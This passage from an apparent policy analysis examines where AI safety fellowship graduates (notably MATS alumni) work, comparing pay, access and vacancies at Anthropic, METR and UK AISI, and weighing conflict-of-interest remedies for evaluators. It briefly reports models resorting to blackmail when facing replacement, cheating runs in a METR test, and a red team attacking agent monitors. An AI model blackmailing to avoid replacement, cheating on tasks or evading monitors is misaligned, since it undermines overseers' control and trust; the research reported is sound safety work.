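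This figure is almost certainly not the share who work for one. Another column shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, or about 101 people. Of the 106 respondents, at least $86 + 101 - 106 = 81$ must therefore be in both columns. If the columns recorded separate employers, at least three-quarters of the respondents would have had two. A safety team at a developer might count in both, but then nearly every MATS alumnus in the sample would work for a developer, which contradicts most other evidence about where they go.

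The survey's timing also makes these figures implausible. According to the column, 87% of respondents from the summer 2025 cohort, and all 18 from its extension, were at frontier developers, but that cohort was still at MATS for much of the quarter in which the survey took place. The column may record something other than a current job, such as interest in working for a developer or contact with its staff, or a programming error may have turned other answers into yes.

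The analysis is also inconsistent. Its written summary puts 50–80% or more of respondents at safety non-profits or companies, while its table shows at least 83% for every cohort. It describes the columns only as self-reported yes-or-no answers that include "current employer type", and does not explain how one person could have several employer types. Until someone publishes the original question and the rule for coding the answers, the column cannot be used as a placement rate.

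Even a correct column would cover only the 123 alumni who replied, about 28% of the roughly 446 MATS had by the end of 2025. Because the others' answers are unknown, any share for all alumni could lie anywhere in a range about 72 percentage points wide. *MATS fellow selection*, the larger set of analyses that includes this one, warns that the survey attracts engaged and successful alumni and should serve only as an upper limit on MATS's impact.

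### How many safety jobs are at developers?

We don't have a figure for the share of graduates' safety jobs that are on developers' own teams. Call this share $f$. If 75% of MATS alumni work in safety, about 9% work in capabilities, and all the capabilities jobs are at frontier developers, then the share of alumni at developers is roughly $0.09 + 0.75f$.

| Share of safety jobs at developers ($f$) | Share of all alumni at developers |
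|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 65% |

All of these rows are compatible with MATS's published percentages. The bottom row seems unlikely, since alumni also work at many non-profits, universities and start-ups, and the top row probably underestimates how many safety researchers the developers employ. A reasonable guess is between 20% and 50%.

The only public list of individual alumni that helps much is a small one. MATS features 12 former fellows on its website, with short accounts of their careers:

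| Current or most recent role given | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 2 (both at Anthropic) |
| Government AI institute | 1 (UK AISI) |
| Independent testing organisation | 1 (Apollo Research) |
| University | 1 (an undergraduate working with Redwood Research) |
| Other, including non-profits, start-ups and independent research | 7 |

Two of 12 is 17%, but MATS chose these people to promote the programme, so the proportion means very little. Some entries are also old: one still describes Apollo Research as new, and the undergraduate may have graduated by now. The list does show how varied the careers are. One of the Anthropic researchers started a doctorate after MATS, then left academia for the company in 2024. The alumnus who leads UK AISI's work on model transparency had worked on interpretability rather than evaluation before joining. A third used to be an evaluator at UK AISI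 and is now looking for work in technical AI safety. So a graduate's first job can be a poor guide to where they are a few years later.

Alumni seem interested in alternatives to developers. Kidd has written that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at a government AI institute, and that several were working at UK AISI. But people can express interest in a job they would not take, and an institute with about 100 technical staff could not employ most of the people who would like to work there.

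Developers have been hiring quickly. Kidd said in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. Anthropic does not seem to publish the team's size, but a team of 25 that tripled would hire 50 people in a year. That is about as many as METR and UK AISI together would need to hire if both grew by 25% and lost 15% of their staff. If developers' teams keep growing faster than independent ones, a larger share of graduates will end up at developers even if nobody's preferences change.

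During their training, graduates also meet possible employers, both frontier developers and independent organisations. In spring 2024, MATS arranged for fellows in its London extension to visit Google DeepMind's offices, where they could pitch their projects to leading safety researchers. Their shared office hosted regular talks by outside organisations, including Apollo Research. These contacts could lead to jobs, but they don't show that anyone was hired.

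For people trained in evaluation, $f$ may be lower than for other graduates. Interpretability researchers can join strong teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but have fewer large employers elsewhere. Evaluators can work at METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI and other government institutes, all of which do evaluation as a main part of their work. But evaluators who have learned to build agents and run large experiments have skills that every developer wants. No published dataset separates graduates' destinations by what they studied, so it is impossible to tell which effect is stronger.

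The previous section's estimate of 24 new independent evaluators a year depends on the assumption that half of the trained evaluators who stay in the field work outside frontier developers. If only 30% did, the programmes would produce about 14 a year, and if 70% did, about 34.

### Moves between testers and developers

A graduate may start at an independent organisation and later join a developer, or move the other way. Most documented moves, such as Tom Cunningham's from OpenAI to METR in 2025, are from developers to independent organisations, but this is probably because those moves are easier to see.

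Moves to developers are harder to trace, because organisations like to announce experienced recruits, while someone who leaves METR for a developer may record it only on a personal profile. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes Gabriel Wu, who took an interpretability bootcamp, worked with the Alignment Research Center (the non-profit that METR grew out of) and then joined OpenAI's alignment staff. His work at the centre was not necessarily evaluation, so this is at most a related case. The essay also describes Adam Kaufman, who did MATS at Redwood Research and stayed there as a member of its technical staff. These examples were selected to show that training programmes can change careers, so they cannot show which direction is more common.

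Even a modest rate of movement adds up over a career. Suppose a share $a$ of independent evaluators moves to developers each year, and a share $b$ of the evaluators at developers moves out. If a group all start outside the developers and everyone stays in evaluation, the share still outside after $t$ years is

$$x_t = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}\,(1-a-b)^t$$

With invented rates of 10% for $a$ and 5% for $b$, 63% of the group would be outside frontier developers after five years and 46% after ten, and the share would eventually settle at one third. Of the 24 new independent evaluators in the middle estimate, about 15 would be independent after five years, including one or two who had worked at a developer and returned. A survey taken six months after graduation would miss these later moves.

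Someone could measure these rates fairly cheaply. METR names its technical staff on its website, so a researcher could save the list every few months and look up anyone who disappeared from it. With 27 people, a single departure changes the annual rate by almost four percentage points, so several years of data, or several organisations, would be necessary. Government institutes could publish anonymous totals of where leavers go, which would also help them to manage conflicts of interest. (Why people move is the subject of the next section.)

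### Would they have gone there without the training?

Where graduates work does not show how a programme changed their careers. If a MATS fellow joins Anthropic, MATS may have drawn them into AI safety from another field, brought forward a move that was already likely, or diverted them from joining an independent tester. The effect on the supply of independent evaluators differs in each case.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated might well have found their own way into the field. Among those who got past the first round of a job application, 8% said MATS had not contributed to their progress. Most of the others credited it with improving their skills or CV, but few people can judge accurately what would have happened to them without it.

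Coefficient Giving surveyed a wider group in 2023. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included staff at AI companies and non-profits. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% of them said at least one of the four main influences on their careers was a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, while only six people named MATS, which was still new. The 60% is probably too high, because Coefficient Giving found many of the respondents through organisations it funds, and they knew who was running the survey. The published results do not compare respondents at developers with those elsewhere.

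A better test would compare people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed. The MATS waiting list could provide the comparison group. About 63 applicants whom mentors had ranked went on the list for summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection*. Any who later got places would have to be analysed separately. Eighteen months after the decision, a researcher could look up everyone's employer and sort the jobs into the categories used above, ideally without knowing who had attended MATS.

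Suppose the training raised the share of people who join developers from 12% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 325 people in each group, which would take more than five waiting lists of the size described above. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% would take only about 72 people in each group, so one such list would be nearly enough. Several fellowships could also pool their data, but they would have to agree on what counts as a developer and as an evaluation job.

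The comparison could understate MATS's effect, because people who missed out on MATS might join another fellowship. It would also measure the effect on borderline applicants, not on the strongest ones, who might have had job offers from developers anyway. But unlike a randomised trial, it would not require MATS to turn away anyone a mentor wanted. Most of the data also already exist. None of the 17 programmes mentioned above has published any comparison with people it rejected.

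## Why do evaluators move to developers, and what could keep them outside?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of evaluators who left independent jobs for frontier developers, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from what each employer offers. Pay is probably the main reason for people who leave government. Developers also have far more vacancies, which may matter nearly as much. Access to models is a weaker reason for evaluators than for other safety researchers, because independent evaluators already have some access.

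### Pay

Three jobs from 2026 are similar enough to compare. The work in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* includes building autonomous AI systems, evaluating them and developing defences against them. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* runs models on tasks, checks the results and writes them up. Members of AISI's *Control Red Team* attack the monitors that developers use to catch misbehaving agents. A fourth job, the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026), shows what a British research institute pays for related work.

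| Employer | Location | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | $320,000–850,000 |
| METR | Berkeley | $286,000–503,000 |
| AISI | London | £65,000–145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | London | £45,505–51,241 |

The ranges cover different levels of seniority, and London generally pays less than San Francisco. Anthropic's fellowship gives a rough way to adjust for location. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows get $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 in Britain, or £0.60 for every dollar. If Anthropic scaled salaries the same way, the bottom of its range would be £192,000 in London. AISI's most senior package is £145,000, or about £167,000 with the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of base salary. So AISI's best-paid technical staff could probably earn more in one of Anthropic's lowest-paid red-team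 jobs.

METR's salaries are much closer to Anthropic's. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and the bottom of its range is only 11% below Anthropic's, though the top is 41% below. The bigger difference is probably equity, which METR cannot offer because it is a non-profit. Anthropic offers to match donations of equity, so its staff evidently receive some, and that equity could be worth more than the difference in salary.

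METR has also raised its pay quickly. Its range for research engineers in 2024 was $180,000 to $420,000. By March 2026 it was offering researchers $250,000 to $450,000, and by June the bottom of the range had risen by another 14%. AISI's top package has been £145,000 since at least April 2025, when JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team* listed that figure. AISI has since raised the base salary within that package by £5,835 and cut the technical allowance by the same amount.

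### Access, colleagues and vacancies

Developers' staff can study how training shapes a model, and can change the training to see what happens. Outsiders rarely can, so access is a strong reason to move for someone who wants to know why a model deceives. AISI may be a better place to measure how often models deceive, because it offers pre-release access to several developers' models. Its control red team tests monitors from both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whereas an employee of either company would not normally see the other's. AISI also advertises "ample" computing power, though no published figures allow a comparison with a developer's.

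The senior colleagues at outside evaluators and at developers are harder to compare. AISI's red team has about a dozen people, who have spent two years breaking developers' safeguards. It is a good place to learn, but the team is so small that losing one or two senior people changes the job for everyone else. A large developer can absorb such losses more easily.

Developers have far more vacancies than independent evaluation organizations. A job board carrying Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) listed 408 open roles at the company in July. Most probably had nothing to do with evaluation, but METR had only two technical vacancies in June. AISI was recruiting red-teamers until the end of September, though its careers page has at least once listed no open technical roles. An evaluator whose contract is ending, or who wants to live in another city, may join a developer simply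 because it is hiring.

### What MATS fellows said they wanted

When surveyed about which employers they would like to see at a career fair, the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort ranked Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI highest. MATS does not seem to have published a newer ranking. This one is weak evidence about evaluators because most of the cohort worked on other subjects, especially interpretability, where developers had some of the strongest teams. The fellows may also have ranked employers they wanted to hear from above those they wanted to join.

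MATS staff offered several explanations at the time. Fellows wanted to continue the research they had started, and more people had come to believe that the most useful work would happen inside developers or at testers with privileged access. Staff also suspected that some people saw evaluation as leaving the hard problem for someone else to solve. This last explanation is about prestige and may have weakened as METR's time-horizon results have become widely known.

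Money was probably not most fellows' main motive. Mentors in that cohort rated how committed each fellow was to reducing AI risk, on a scale where 5 out of 10 meant the fellow might switch focus if the work became too personally inconvenient. They rated 85% of fellows at 6 or higher. Among the fellows rated 5 or lower, 63% had mentors at developers, compared with 27% of the others. Mentors at developers may have been stricter, or their streams may have attracted less committed people, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. Mentors also gave the ratings before any fellow had turned down a large salary.

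### Developers' own fellowships

Developers now compete with independent programmes for trainees as well as staff. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a project that an Anthropic researcher has proposed, and over 65% have published their work. Some of this work is clearly evaluation. In one project, fellows tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. In another, fellows built agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts.

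In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship whose priority areas include safety evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing may be a coincidence, and applicants would care more about the fellowship's terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | MATS, winter 2027 |
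|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | About 21 weeks | 12 weeks, often extended |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week (about $16,700 a month) | Paid monthly | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | API credits and other support | Up to $16,000 a month |
| Access to internal systems | Mostly works with public models and tools | None | Depends on the mentor |
| Fellows later hired by the developer | Over 35% | Too early to know | No published figure |

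Anthropic's stipend is about 2.6 times that of MATS, although MATS's free housing narrows the gap. The gap was wider in autumn 2026, when MATS paid $5,000 a month. Anthropic pays fellows in London at an annual rate of about £120,000, which is more than the government's AISI pays at the third of its five levels. Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a PhD, published papers or previous experience of machine learning.

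An earlier page, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, put the share of the first cohort who joined Anthropic at over 40%, so later cohorts probably had a lower rate. If 150 of the 200 fellows have finished (a guess), Anthropic has hired more than 50 of them in under two years, or around 30 a year. The middle estimate for all the independent programmes was 24 new independent evaluators a year. Most of Anthropic's 30 probably do other kinds of safety research, but this one company may be hiring fellows about as fast as all the independent programmes together produce evaluators.

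Anthropic chooses fellows partly for qualities it would want in staff, so some of them would have joined it anyway. The fellowship can also lead to independent work. Anthropic reports that it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, though it gives no number, and someone who learns to test models as a fellow could go on to METR. The fellowship also covers subjects other than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems.

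We don't know how many applicants choose between these programmes. Some have to, because OpenAI's pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and overlaps with two MATS cohorts. The programmes could easily find out how many by asking everyone who declines an offer where they are going instead.

### Is a move to a developer a loss?

People who think evaluators should stay outside argue that developers can already attract almost anyone they want, whereas governments and non-profits cannot. A developer that fails to hire one evaluator will hire another who is nearly as good. METR already struggles to find enough people, so each departure harms its work, especially when a supervisor leaves. An outside evaluator can also compare several companies and warn the public about any of them, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

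Others defend these moves, arguing that whoever builds the most powerful AI should have an excellent safety team. Developers' staff can get a problem fixed before release, while an outsider can only report it. Staff can also do research that needs internal access, and they often learn engineering faster among many experienced colleagues. Some will later return to independent work with knowledge that is hard to get outside, as METR's founder did after working at OpenAI. MATS has also said it would rather developers hire people who care about safety than people who don't.

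Much of the disagreement is about how replaceable people are. Let $v_O$ be the value of a person's work at an outside tester and $v_D$ the value of their work at a developer. Let $r_O$ and $r_D$ be the shares of that value that each employer would get from its next-best candidate. Then the move is a net loss if

$$v_O(1 - r_O) > v_D(1 - r_D)$$

Suppose an evaluator's work is equally valuable at a developer and at an independent tester. If, to use invented numbers, the developer's next-best candidate is 90% as good and the tester's is 50% as good, the evaluator adds five times as much by staying outside. If the tester's next-best candidate is also 90% as good, moving to the developer makes no difference.

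People who see evaluators' moves to developers as a loss would need to show that posts at outside testers stay empty or go to much weaker candidates, and that an extra outside evaluator finds problems developers miss or changes what developers do. There is decent evidence that senior posts are hard to fill with comparable candidates, but very little for junior posts, since many juniors are competing for few of them. Outside testers do find real weaknesses, but nobody has estimated what one more tester would add.

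Defenders of these moves would need to show that safety staff at developers change what gets released, that new hires enlarge the safety teams instead of taking jobs other candidates would have filled, and that a fair number of people return. The reported closure of OpenAI's safety teams counts against the claim about releases, because a company can dissolve a safety team at any time. There are individual cases of people returning, but no published rate.

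The case for moving to a developer is weaker for evaluators than for interpretability researchers, because the best outside testers already have some of the access that makes developers attractive. A senior evaluator's move from METR or AISI to a developer is therefore probably a net loss, though a junior evaluator's move often isn't, especially if no independent employer had a job for them.

### Could the hope of a job soften an evaluator's findings?

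An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Evaluators also have opportunities to go easy on the developer, because they make many judgements that outsiders never see. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the headline result depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating runs. An evaluator could favour the developer in such a decision without saying anything false, and perhaps without noticing.

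The size of the temptation depends on three things. If a harsh report lowers the chance of a job offer by $\Delta p$, the job pays $G$ more a year, and the evaluator expects to stay for $T$ years, the report has an expected cost to the evaluator of

$$C = \Delta p \times G \times T$$

Someone earning £110,000 a year at AISI could earn £192,000 a year at a developer for four years. If a harsh report cut their chance of an offer by ten percentage points, it would cost them about £33,000 on average. But $\Delta p$ could also be negative, meaning that the report would raise their chance of an offer. Developers hire red-teamers to find faults, so a severe and accurate finding may be the best evidence an applicant can show. Evaluators would then be tempted to exaggerate, or to choose dramatic tests over useful ones.

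No published study seems to show that an AI evaluator has softened a finding in the hope of a job. The best evidence comes from other industries. Brundage and colleagues note that finance and information-security auditing limit staff moves and require disclosure because familiarity and self-interest can bias audits. They also describe a related pressure on auditing organisations, which may believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. That pressure would remain even if no evaluator wanted to change jobs.

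A British case that involved no evaluator is evidence that such a conflict can damage trust in a public body, though not that anyone changed a decision. Matt Clifford, who chaired the public research funder ARIA, took a senior job at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. In a letter of 4 September 2026, the chair of the science committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government when a conflict becomes too serious to manage through recusal, which means stepping aside from particular decisions (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that Clifford had resigned as chair.

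Researchers could measure the bias by asking evaluators to classify the same ambiguous transcripts, after telling a randomly chosen group that the model came from a company where they would like to work and telling the rest that it came from somewhere else. If the first group recorded fewer failures, the bias would be real, and its size would show how strict the rules need to be. Until then, the best protection is probably to have several people check the judgements, as METR and AISI already do. This works less well if the whole team hopes to work for the same company.

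### Remedies

**Higher public pay.** Nearly half of AISI's top package is already an allowance on top of normal civil service pay, and its red-team posts are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. A further rise would be affordable but not obviously good value. Paying 100 technical staff £50,000 more each would cost £5 million a year before employment taxes. If that prevented five departures a year, it would cost £1 million per departure prevented. Giving the same rise only to the 20 people hardest to replace would cost £1 million a year and might prevent most of the departures that matter. It could also cause resentment among the other 80 and draw people from other public bodies. AISI's lowest package is already well above the top of the Turing Institute's range.

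Brundage and colleagues suggest creating an organization to oversee auditors. It would have the legal powers of a public body but pay more than government does, as some American financial regulators do.

Longer contracts would help with retention and conflicts of interest. AISI advertised some posts of 12 to 24 months in 2024, and later a six-month residency. Someone on a one-year contract has to start looking for work after perhaps eight months, possibly while testing a model from a likely employer. But longer contracts would make it harder to replace people whose skills have gone out of date, and could commit an institute to salaries beyond its current budget. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether longer contracts keep evaluators from leaving.

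**Senior career tracks.** AISI's career track for these posts has five pay levels, but it ends early. The top level is a single salary with no range, only £10,000 above the level below, and the base salary is the same at both. Someone promoted to it at 30 would have no further rise. METR has more room to raise senior pay. It says it may pay exceptional researchers "much higher than this stated range", and it has a budget for management coaching. Senior posts use money that could pay for juniors, but they are probably still worth it because the number of senior people limits how many juniors an organisation can train.

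Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditors and the companies they audit. They accept that long periods could be too restrictive when there are so few experts. They suggest that a developer's recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit as subcontractors, but not lead it. Lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company, which may be difficult for former staff because shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

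Making people who leave an outside tester wait unpaid before joining a developer would surely deter applicants. Paying them during the wait would be cheap: if five of AISI's technical staff left for developers each year, six months' pay for each at £110,000 a year would cost £275,000. California law generally voids contracts that stop people from taking another job, so METR, which is based there, would probably have to rely on voluntary agreements. In most cases, it may be enough to keep anyone who joins a developer out of its dealings with their former employer for a year.

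Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and disclosure of any financial or advisory ties. Requiring evaluators to disclose job talks with developers would be a sensible addition. An evaluator who applies to a developer, or agrees to an interview, would tell a conflicts officer and stop working on that developer's models. Casual conversations at conferences would have to be exempt, because otherwise everybody would break the rule. The policy would cost little money, but a team of a dozen may struggle to replace someone in the middle of a test. A larger problem is that evaluators may hide their job talks if they fear their manager will find out, so the officer should keep the details confidential, and evaluators who disclose should not lose pay or promotion.

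A funder could require fellows to repay their stipend if they joined a developer within, say, two years. No AI safety fellowship seems to have tried this, and it would probably fail. The 12-week MATS stipend is $19,200, about three weeks' pay at the bottom of Anthropic's range, so a developer could easily repay it for them. Graduates who couldn't find an independent job would have to choose between owing the stipend and staying unemployed. The strongest applicants could also easily choose Anthropic's fellowship instead, which pays far more.

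A reward would do less harm than a penalty. A $20,000 bonus for each graduate who spent two years as an independent evaluator would cost about $480,000 a year, at the middle estimate of 24 graduates a year. Most of the money would go to people who would have taken those jobs anyway, and the bonus would create no new ones.
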